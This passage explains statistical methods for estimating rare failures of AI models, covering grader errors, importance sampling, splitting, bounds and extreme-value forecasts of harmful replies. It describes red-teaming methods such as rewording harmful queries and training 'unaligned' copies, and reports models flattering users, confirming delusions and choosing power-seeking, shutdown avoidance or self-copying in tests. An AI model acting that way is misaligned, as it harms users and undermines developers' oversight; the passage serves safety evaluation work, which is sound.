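A company can avoid subtracting false positives by having people check every flag. If they confirm c failures among n conversations, the estimated failure rate is c / (n × s). In the worked example, nine confirmed failures divided by 0.9 gives an estimate of ten failures. False positives add to the reading time but no longer distort the estimate, as long as the reviewers judge the flags correctly.

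Reading all the flags would take reviewers about 500 hours a day at three minutes each. Adding a stronger model between the cheap grader and the reviewers reduces that time. Suppose the stronger model keeps 90% of the real failures it receives and 1% of the false flags. Reviewers then read about 108 conversations a day, eight of them real failures, which takes about five and a half hours. If the cheap grader costs a hundredth of a cent per conversation and the stronger model costs a cent, the two cost about $1,100 a day, compared with $100,000 for using the stronger model on everything.

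Using two graders in sequence lowers sensitivity. Each grader misses some failures, so together they catch 81%. The stronger model may also do worse than this example assumes, because it sees only conversations that the first grader flagged. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three graders were all wrong about a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) graded 1.5 million conversations with Claude in two stages. A small model removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a stronger one graded the rest for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions. The small model wrongly removed about 12% of the moderate or severe cases. The stronger model found a severe risk of distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. People checked its grades on only 50 conversations.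 Even if all 50 had been acceptable and the model had flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still have been as high as 6%, about 80 times the reported rate of severe cases. The check therefore could not rule out that many of the severe cases were mistakes.

A grader can also decline to decide. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let a model grade factual answers only when it is confident. Otherwise the grader searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it leaves the case to a person. The paper uses labelled examples to set the confidence thresholds so that the error rate among the grader's verdicts stays below a chosen limit. That limit gives little protection against rare failures. If the model being graded fails once in a million conversations, a grader that passes everything has an error rate of one in a million but misses every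 failure.

### Checking the outputs that nobody flagged

People can estimate how many failures a grader misses by reading a random sample of the outputs it passed. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) checked an automated classifier this way, but sampled from each of its verdicts so that both misses and false flags could appear. The annotator then rechecked the 13 outputs where the two had disagreed and changed ten labels, all in the classifier's favour. Agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper notes that the recheck could only raise agreement, because nobody rechecked the outputs where the two had agreed.

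Random checks quickly reveal when a grader misses common failures, but they are far too slow for rare ones. Reading 1,000 unflagged conversations takes 50 hours, and even if all of them are acceptable, the example assistant could still have 30,000 unflagged failures a day. Showing that it has at most one a day would take about 1.5 million hours of reading.

Testing a grader on planted failures takes much less work. If a company gives the grader 300 known failures and it catches 270, its sensitivity to failures of that kind is 90%, give or take about three points. Most of the work is in collecting realistic examples, which should resemble the model's own writing because style strongly affects graders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many a model grader missed. AISI still reports the grader's results as lower bounds,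 since the grader may miss other cases.

Some graders also rely on a model's visible reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that this reasoning is becoming less informative.

### Errors in the answer key

Accuracy tests have a similar problem when the answer key is wrong, because a correct answer counts as a failure. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) explains that developers rarely revisit a benchmark's labels after its release and often copy them, errors included, into later benchmarks. Land used patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or had no objectively right answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions.

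Even a 3% rate of wrong labels is too high when models rarely fail. On 1,000 questions, a model that is right 99% of the time makes about ten real mistakes, while 30 wrong labels would add about 30 false ones. A model that is right 98% of the time would score about 95.1%, compared with 96.0% for the better model. The better model makes half as many mistakes, but its measured error rate would be only about a fifth lower.

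Wrong labels can reverse a ranking. If the weaker model had learned to reproduce half of the wrong answers in the key, it would gain about 1.5 points and overtake the better one. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier research in which label errors could lead people to choose the weaker model, and notes that small errors can remain even after careful revision. A larger test does not correct this bias if the new questions have the same share of wrong labels, because it reduces only the random error in the score.

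## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary sampling

A test without failures puts a ceiling on a model's failure rate but does not estimate it. To estimate the rate by ordinary sampling, a tester has to wait for failures and count them. In n independent samples at a failure rate of p, the expected count is np, and the actual count typically differs from it by about the square root of np. The relative error of the estimate is therefore about

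1 / √(np).

Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 100 failures on average, or 100/p samples, where p is the failure rate. If the example assistant fails once in ten million conversations, that is a billion conversations, or a hundred days of traffic. A test that finds no failures needs only about 3/p samples to show that the rate is no higher than p, so an estimate with a 10% error needs about 33 times as many samples.

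Many decisions need less precision. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) ask only that an estimate fall within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of runs. Direct sampling still needs about 3/p samples per run to meet this standard, where p is the true failure rate, because with fewer samples too many runs contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. Estimating the rate of a failure that occurs once in a billion replies would take about three billion replies.

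### Importance sampling

A tester can avoid the wait by drawing replies from a source that fails often, such as an altered copy of the model, and then correcting for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. For one fixed query, let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y, and let h(y) be 1 if that reply is a failure and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability is

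e = the sum over all replies y of P(y) × h(y).

Now let Q(y) be the probability that the source gives the same reply. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

e = the sum over all replies y of Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y).

The tester draws k replies from the source, counts each failure as P(y)/Q(y) instead of 1, and divides the total by k. The result is right on average for any source that can produce every failure the original can.

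Suppose a model has only two bad replies to a medical question. It names the wrong drug six times in a million and the wrong dose twice in a million, so e is eight in a million. An altered copy names the wrong drug 30% of the time and the wrong dose 10% of the time. Each bad reply then has a weight of 0.00002. In 1,000 replies from the copy, the tester would see about 400 failures, so the estimate would be about 400 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or eight in a million. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 83 million replies to be as precise.

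An ideal source would produce only failures and would raise all their probabilities by the same factor. Every weight would then equal e, so a single reply would be enough to find e exactly. Nobody can build that source without knowing e. Real sources raise some failures more than others, so the weights vary. This variation is worse for language models because the weight of a reply is the product of one ratio for each token. If the original gives each of 100 tokens a probability only 5% higher than the source does, the weight is about 130.

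### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) first formally stated the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. In their version, the input is random and the model always picks its most probable next token. The task is to estimate how often the model picks one particular token.

They tested three very small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters. The target tokens had true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once.

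Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs. One made tokens more likely the more they seemed to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other changed an input one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which can estimate the probability of a target output without finding any input that produces it. Activations are the internal numbers from which a model computes its output. The better of their two versions records the final activations for many random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then joins every first part to every second part, so 65,536 recorded activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model pick the target. The method assumes the two parts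 are independent, which a lack of correlation does not guarantee.

Both importance sampling methods scored better than extrapolation, and all three beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue extrapolation, because an output's probability can sometimes be estimated even when nobody can find an input that produces it. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards from. Searching for an input that produces a given code would be hopeless, but anyone could estimate the code's probability by treating the codes as random.

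A re-evaluation in July 2026 changed the ranking. With a true rate p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

On this scale, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true rates in practice. They scored the unadjusted estimates with a formula that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

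Without the adjustment, the input searches often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu added a method that moves through the space of activations in stages. Its estimates were centred closest to the true rates, but its errors varied more from token to token. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, it scored best on two of the three models and tied with extrapolation on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that a developer screening for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer.

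The rarest results are uncertain under any scoring rule. A token with a rate of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the measured rate treated as the true one has a standard error of about 48%. Activation methods can also count activations that no real text would produce. Harmful advice can take many forms, so a developer could not block it the way they could block a single token.

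### Rare harmful replies to a fixed query

Angell and colleagues instead hold the query fixed and study how replies vary by chance. They repeatedly sampled the five models' replies to 313 harmful queries and got these results.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy reply | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
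| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more queries after over 1,000 replies per query. The full experiment used more than three million replies from each model, so a method that needs fewer would be useful.

For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues drew replies from an altered copy of each model. They shifted the copy's internal activations so that it refused less often. A stronger shift produces more failures, but it also moves the copy further from the original and makes the importance weights more uneven.

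The researchers limited the unevenness of the weights in two ways. They can have the altered copy write only the opening tokens and the original model write the rest. Each later token then contributes a factor of one to the weight, because it has the same probability under the sampling source as under the original model. They can also blend the two models at each token. If half of the blend comes from the original, no token can contribute a factor above two. The researchers chose the settings by a search over a tenth of the queries, then used the same source for every query.

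Estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Across their experiments, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for estimating how often models invent facts or flatter the user in response to harmless queries. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than inventing facts.

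The experiment provides little evidence about failure rates far below one in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary replies contain one failure on average, so the ordinary estimates used for comparison are rough. The researchers also left out queries for which ordinary sampling found no failure. A query with a true rate of one in 100,000 would be included only if a failure happened to appear, and its ordinary estimate would then be at least ten times too high.

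Importance sampling estimates how often the automatic judge would flag the original model's replies, rightly or wrongly, so it does not correct the judge's mistakes.

The method also requires access to a model's internals, which the public does not have for ChatGPT or Claude. A developer could use it on its own models, but the tests covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

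### Rewording and unseen queries

A small change in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 queries. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply to one query, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, was five in a trillion. The worst rewording raised it to 1.5 in a thousand, 300 million times as high.

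The lower figure is too small to check by direct sampling, because observing even 100 failures would take about 20 trillion replies. The higher figures are easier to check. For each of 100 queries, the researchers drew 100 ordinary replies to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewording. The share of queries that produced at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% with Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% with Phi-4. A developer who estimates the risk of one wording may therefore learn very little about the risk when thousands of users ask for the same thing in their own words.

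Estimates for many queries are more informative together. Let F(t) be the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most t. If n new queries come independently from the same population, the chance that at least one has a probability above t is

1 − F(t)^n.

For example, if 1% of the tested queries exceed some level of risk, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries and used it to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were close at several levels of risk.

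That test was fairly easy because a random split leaves rewordings of nearly every request in both groups, so the forecast was not tested on new subjects. The formula also gives a zero chance of exceeding any risk level that no tested query exceeded, however many new queries arrive. Estimating the chance of higher risks requires extrapolation, such as the one Jones and colleagues make with extreme value theory.

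### Copying promising partial replies

Splitting methods break a rare event into several more likely steps. If a reply has to pass through five stages to become harmful, and one in ten of the replies that reach each stage gets through it, the probability of a harmful reply is one in 100,000. A tester can measure each step with a few hundred samples by repeatedly copying the partial replies that got furthest. Parulekar and Liu's method applies the same idea to activations.

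In October 2026, Liu, Didier and colleagues introduced a version for whole replies that uses only the original model, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Suppose it starts with 100 partial replies, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, two of them look likely to turn harmful and 98 do not. The method redraws 50 replies from each group and splits the group's total weight equally among them. Each reply in the group that looks likely to turn harmful now has a weight of 0.0004, and each reply in the other group has a weight of 0.0196.

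The model then continues each copy separately, and the method regroups the copies at regular intervals. The estimate is the total weight of the replies that end in failure. If five of the promising copies in the example fail and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. At that rate, one hundred ordinary replies would probably have contained no failures.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average whatever rule they use to judge which replies look promising, though a bad rule makes individual estimates less reliable. Early in a reply, they group the text by the model's internal activations, because a harmfulness score is not very informative after a few words, and they switch to the score later.

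They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, using one prompt that produced a toxic story in about 12 of every million samples. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples, the average estimate from one of their better versions was within 4% of the reference rate. When they ran Angell and colleagues' method with the same budget, its average estimate was 35% too high.

These percentages make the comparison look more decisive than it is. The reference came from about a million ordinary samples, which at that rate means only 13 failures, so its standard error is about 28%. Estimates from individual runs also varied by more than the rate itself. By Liu and colleagues' own measure, their best version was only as good as ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples. By the same measure, Angell and colleagues' method did worse than direct sampling on this prompt, although only 11%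 of its runs gave an estimate of zero, compared with the roughly 84% that would be expected from direct sampling.

When the method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, harmful replies occurred at rates of 0.25% to 3.8%. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would usually have found some, so these tests do little to show that the method works on rare failures.

### Training a source without examples

Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure in order to build and tune their source, and these may be as hard to find as the failures they want to count. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with iterative unalignment, which trains an altered copy of the model to approach the failure step by step. The training needs a signal that rises as the copy gets closer to the failure, even before any failure occurs. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal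 could be the probability that it issues a delete command. Many of the resulting runs would not count as failures because the agent lacked the extra permissions, but real failures would become common enough to study. A penalty during training keeps the copy close to the original model.

Yang and colleagues mostly tested the method on harmless events, such as a particular word appearing in the next 50 tokens. They could use the model's next-token probabilities to calculate the true rates of these events, down to one in a billion, with an error of about 1%. Their evidence for very low rates is therefore much stronger than that of the other studies.

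For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and events with rates between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the trained source needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the rate within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including the computing used for training, iterative unalignment used about 950 times less computing than direct sampling.

The savings were smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest saving in computing was about elevenfold. For the most common of these combinations, which appeared in 0.7% of outputs, training a source used far more computing than it saved.

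The estimates are also coarse. With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 15. If a developer estimated with similar accuracy that the example assistant failed once in 100 million conversations, it could actually fail anywhere from two or three times a year to once or twice a day.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method that needs no altered copy of the model. They start with one reply, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending. They keep or reject the new version according to a score, repeat this many times, and correct for the bias towards high scores. They used the method to study how often a story model writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their events, with slightly more computing than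 their own method used, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

A word is an easy target because its probability is an obvious training signal. Nobody has shown that an equally good signal exists for something like dangerous medical advice.

### When the source misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling is right on average, but nearly every individual estimate can be too low. In the medical example, suppose a different altered copy names the wrong dose 40% of the time and the wrong drug only once in 100,000 replies. The weights are now 0.000005 for the wrong dose and 0.6 for the wrong drug.

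In 99% of runs with 1,000 replies, the wrong drug never appears and the estimate is about two in a million, a quarter of the true rate. In the other 1%, it appears, usually once, and the estimate is about 600 in a million. The average over all runs is still the true rate of eight in a million, but a developer would normally do only one run.

A typical run would give the developer no warning. It would contain about 400 failures, all with the same weight, and the usual formula would give a standard error of about 4%. Testers often check the effective sample size, which falls when a few large weights dominate the estimate, but here it would be 400 out of 400, the maximum.

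Yang and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the variance into two parts. For k samples, the variance relative to the square of the true rate is

[(1 − r) + d] / (k × r),

where r is the share of the source's replies that are failures and d measures how unevenly the source has raised the probabilities of different failures. Both altered copies in the medical example fail about 40% of the time. But d is zero for the copy that raised both failures equally and about 22,500 for the other. To calculate d, the developer would have to know about the failure that the source almost never produces.

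Training can make this worse, because a source that learns from the failures it has already produced may concentrate on those and produce others less often, which makes the developer less likely to discover them. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to adjust their training, but they warn that it cannot show whether the source covers failures nobody has seen.

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a source suits only some of the failures. They built sources to produce highly toxic stories, then lowered the threshold for toxicity so that the failure became 6.6 times as common. When they reused the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, and another method that favours likely failures was 61% too low. The versions of Weighted Ensemble they compared were off by 1% to 14%. The researchers knew that the definition had changed and could have built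 a new source, but a developer who has never thought of some kind of failure would not know to build one.

Splitting suffers less from this problem because every token comes from the original model. With ten groups, a kind of failure that never looks promising may get only a tenth of the samples, but its probability in each continuation stays the same. It can still be too rare to appear, in which case the estimate would again be too low.

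Ordinary sampling can expose some of these errors. If the developer in the medical example estimates two failures per million replies but the true rate is eight, a million replies drawn from the original model would contain about eight failures. If the estimate were right, eight or more would appear only about 0.1% of the time. This check needs far fewer replies than a precise estimate, but for a rate of one in ten million it would still take tens of millions. Using several sources built in different ways could also help, unless they all miss the same failures.

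### Estimates, lower bounds and upper bounds

An estimate is a best guess, and the true rate may be above or below it. The true rate is no lower than a lower bound and no higher than an upper bound, either with certainty or at a stated level of confidence.

A developer can get a guaranteed lower bound on the failure rate by adding up the probabilities of known failures. In the medical example, a developer who found only the wrong dose would know that the failure rate was at least two in a million. Finding the wrong drug as well would raise the bound to eight in a million. The bound holds even if the search misses some failures, though it may then be too low to be useful.

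Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat this estimation problem as a search through a tree of the model's possible replies, which branches at every token. They use the model's internal activations to choose which branches to explore. If the opening of a reply counts as harmful, every continuation does too, so they can add the probability of the whole branch to their total at once.

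For one harmful query to Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1.0, a search limited to 1,000 tokens put a lower bound of about four in ten million on the failure rate. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced no failures, and the usual 95% interval ran from zero to 5.2%. Together, the two results leave the true rate uncertain by a factor of more than 100,000.

The lower bound is certain only if the grader is right. In most of their tests, Nazeri and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, even if the reply would not have helped anyone do harm. If some of those replies are acceptable, the true rate of harm could be below the bound.

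A lower bound on the failure rate can disprove a safety claim but cannot support one. If a company promises at most one failure in ten million replies to some query, a valid lower bound of four in ten million shows that it has broken the promise. A bound of one in a trillion would not show that the company had kept it, because the search may have missed almost all of the failures.

A claim that failures are rare enough needs an upper bound on their probability. Importance sampling can supply one only if the tester can prove that the source it samples from makes every failure at least c times as likely as the original model does, which is a demanding condition. The source's failure rate is then at least c times the elicitation probability, so the tester can compute an ordinary upper bound on the source's rate and divide it by c to get an upper bound on the elicitation probability.

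The altered copy that raised both medical errors equally has a c of 50,000. It failed in 400 of 1,000 replies, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 43%, which gives a bound of 8.5 in a million for the original. The other copy raised the wrong drug's probability by a factor of only 1.7, so the same calculation gives a useless bound of about 26%. To prove a large value of c, the tester would need to know something about every possible failure, including those nobody has found, which no one can do for harmful advice in general.

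For now, a developer who wants to show that an open-ended model's failure rate is below some limit needs ordinary samples from that model. Parulekar and Liu likewise present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Such estimates are still useful for comparing two versions of a model or deciding which queries need more testing. A high estimate is also a good reason to delay a release, because the tester can usually confirm it with a few thousand ordinary replies.

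A developer who could calculate the exact elicitation probability for any query would still need to know which queries users will send. If the example assistant failed only on a single query that makes up one ten-millionth of its traffic, a developer who calculated these probabilities for a sample of 10,000 real queries would miss that query 99.9% of the time.

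## Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

A test may show how risk rises towards the riskiest queries a model will meet, even if it misses those queries. If the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a higher elicitation probability than the riskiest of 100, a developer can try to extend the pattern to the riskiest of a million. Jones and colleagues developed a method for this. In a summary for the public, they compare it to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold the water is further down.

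### Extreme value theory

The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods bigger than any on record. The average of many independent measurements tends to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of what they measure. By a similar theorem, the maximum of many independent measurements, suitably rescaled, follows one of only three types of distribution under fairly general conditions.

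The type depends on the tail, meaning how quickly large values become rarer. In the simplest Gumbel case, each equal step up makes values rarer by about the same factor. Fréchet tails are heavier, so the largest value can be far larger than the rest, as with personal wealth. Weibull tails stop at a fixed upper limit. A statistician who knows the type can use fairly large values to estimate how often much larger ones occur. However, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such estimates use only a small part of the sample.

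### Fitting the line and extending it

The developer starts with m queries from the same source as the queries the model will meet in use, and measures the elicitation probability p of each. This gives useful information even if no reply in the test is a failure. The developer then converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p, from −2.63 for a probability of one in a million to −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half. Every possible score corresponds to a probability between zero and one, so a forecast cannot exceed 100%.

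Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, S falls roughly exponentially at high scores, so its logarithm is close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores, treating the highest as a score that about one query in m exceeds, the next as one that two in m exceed, and so on.

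To extend the line, let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, and

−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b) / a.

Converting back gives the forecast probability, e^(−e^(−Q)).

Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q with a sign error, writing ln n − b instead of ln n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct version in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The mistake is probably only in the printed text, because Jones and colleagues could not have reported average errors under two percentage points if they had used the printed formula. In the example below, it would change a forecast of 1.7% to 99.6%.

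The formula also implies that −ln p is proportional to n^(1/a). This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Jones and colleagues support it by analogy with language model training, where the average of −ln p for the correct next token also falls as a power law as developers use more computing power. Trying more queries may resemble training for longer, but the analogy does not prove that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail.

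### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the riskiest has an elicitation probability p of one in 10,000. The tenth riskiest has a probability of one in a million, which is roughly what the riskiest of 100 queries would have. So as the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000, −ln p for the riskiest query falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase in queries, the forecasts are as follows.

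| Number of queries | −ln p of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 1.8 | 16% |

The last row covers one day of the example assistant's traffic, assuming one query per conversation. Sampling one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have produced no failures.

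### Three measures of risk

The table shows forecasts of the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. This risk matters most when someone can find a risky query and repeat it. An attacker with a query that works 1.7% of the time needs about 59 attempts on average to succeed once.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To find it, the developer locates the threshold on the line and reads off the corresponding share of queries. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would have a probability above 10%, so the assistant would receive about four such queries a day. One in 2.4 billion would have a probability above 50%, or about one every 240 days.

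Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to each of n queries. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation, using the measured probabilities for most queries and the line for the rarest. If the line in the example described every query, the average elicitation probability would be about 1.3 in a million. The aggregate risk for 100,000 queries would then be about 12%, although the query most likely to cause a failure would probably do so only about 1.7% of the time. The assistant in the example would fail about 13 times a day.

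### Experiments on dangerous information

Jones and colleagues first forecast how likely models were to reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was trained to help with any request to write 100,000 queries for each substance. They then removed the queries that already contained a key word from the answer.

Sampling many replies to so many queries would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments the researchers calculated the probability that the model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single run of the model per query. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

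For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which they call the log-normal method. Ordinary queries mostly determine that fit, whereas the line depends only on the ten riskiest queries. The table shows the typical factor by which each method's forecasts missed, calculated from the average logarithmic errors, and includes the later experiments on misaligned choices.

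| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The line did better throughout, but its typical miss, a factor of 47, is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average miss cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. For deployments of 90,000 queries, larger tests reduced the typical miss, from a factor of about 22 with 100 test queries to about 16 with 1,000. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 86% for forecasts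 from 900 test queries to deployments of 90,000.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, which also tended to underestimate by more. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased. But even a perfect value of Q would be too low 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a level that one in n exceeds on average. The line is therefore more biased towards overestimation than comparing 34% with 50% suggests.

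To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, the researchers used the probability of a key word, assuming the model had already written the sentence up to that word. They made forecasts only when queries above the threshold were so rare that the test set was not expected to contain one. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets halved the error on a logarithmic scale, so much of the error came from which queries happened to be in each test set. A developer with only one test set cannot reduce the error this way.

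The aggregate forecasts covered up to 500,000 queries, but the researchers reached that number by reusing the original 100,000. These tests therefore provide no evidence about queries too rare to appear among those 100,000.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real replies. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the key word. They kept only substances for which no query in an initial set of 100 had more than a 50% chance of producing the key word. The typical forecast of the worst-query risk was off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that no deployment query would be worse than the worst test query. When the highest probability rose above 50% only in the deployment set, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The paper does not report how often the method raised a false alarm.

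### Experiments on misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also studied whether a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) could lead it to make choices its developers would not want. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered 107 two-option questions. In each question, one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model would pick that option.

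The line's worst-query forecasts missed by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. These errors are small partly because, in some cases, the test had already found a system prompt that made the bad choice likely. When no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, the line had a smaller advantage, with an average error of 14 points against 18 for the log-normal method. The line underestimated in 24% of cases, and the log-normal method in about 90%.

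The researchers also averaged the probabilities over random groups of ten questions, and in related tests took the lowest of the ten. Across these tests, the log-normal method had a slightly smaller average error, at 5.6 percentage points compared with 7.3, but it underestimated 80% of the time. A model's choice between two written options may also poorly predict what it would do as an agent with real tools.

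### Dividing a red-teaming budget

Forecasts can also help with red-teaming, in which people or models search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Suppose a company can afford 50,000 attack prompts from a cheap model or 5,000 from a better one that costs ten times as much per prompt. It can test a few hundred from each, extend the trend line from each test to the full number of prompts, and spend the rest of the budget on the model with the higher forecast.

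Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the cheap model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expensive one. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two choices' worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Using forecasts this way is safer than using them to approve a release, because a wrong forecast wastes some of the search budget but does not expose users to the model.

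### What ten scores can show about a tail

The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the tail, which is described by a number called the tail index. The index is zero for the Gumbel type, positive for Fréchet and negative for Weibull. The worked example assumes an index of zero and gives a forecast of 1.7% for 100,000 queries. If the tail beyond the riskiest test query had an index of 0.3, the forecast would rise to about 20%, while an index of −0.3 would lower it to about 0.3%.

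Ten scores are far too few to distinguish these cases. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a standard formula in which the error of the estimated index shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of scores in the tail. For a Gumbel-type tail and ten scores, the standard error is about 0.3. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' indices takes at least 1,570 tail scores from each model.

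Zhou's experiments show that a small sample can easily mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the index was 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it. The pilot data had passed a standard check of how well the assumed distribution fitted them. A developer who sees ten points close to a line therefore has little assurance that points beyond them will also lie close to it.

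Zhou also found that the toxicity scores looked heavy-tailed only because they were probabilities, which cannot exceed one. After transforming the scores to remove this limit, Zhou judged the tails to be of the Gumbel type. This supports Jones and colleagues' assumption, though for different scores and only weakly, because the estimates used only about 300 tail scores per model and the 95% interval was entirely below zero for two of the four models.

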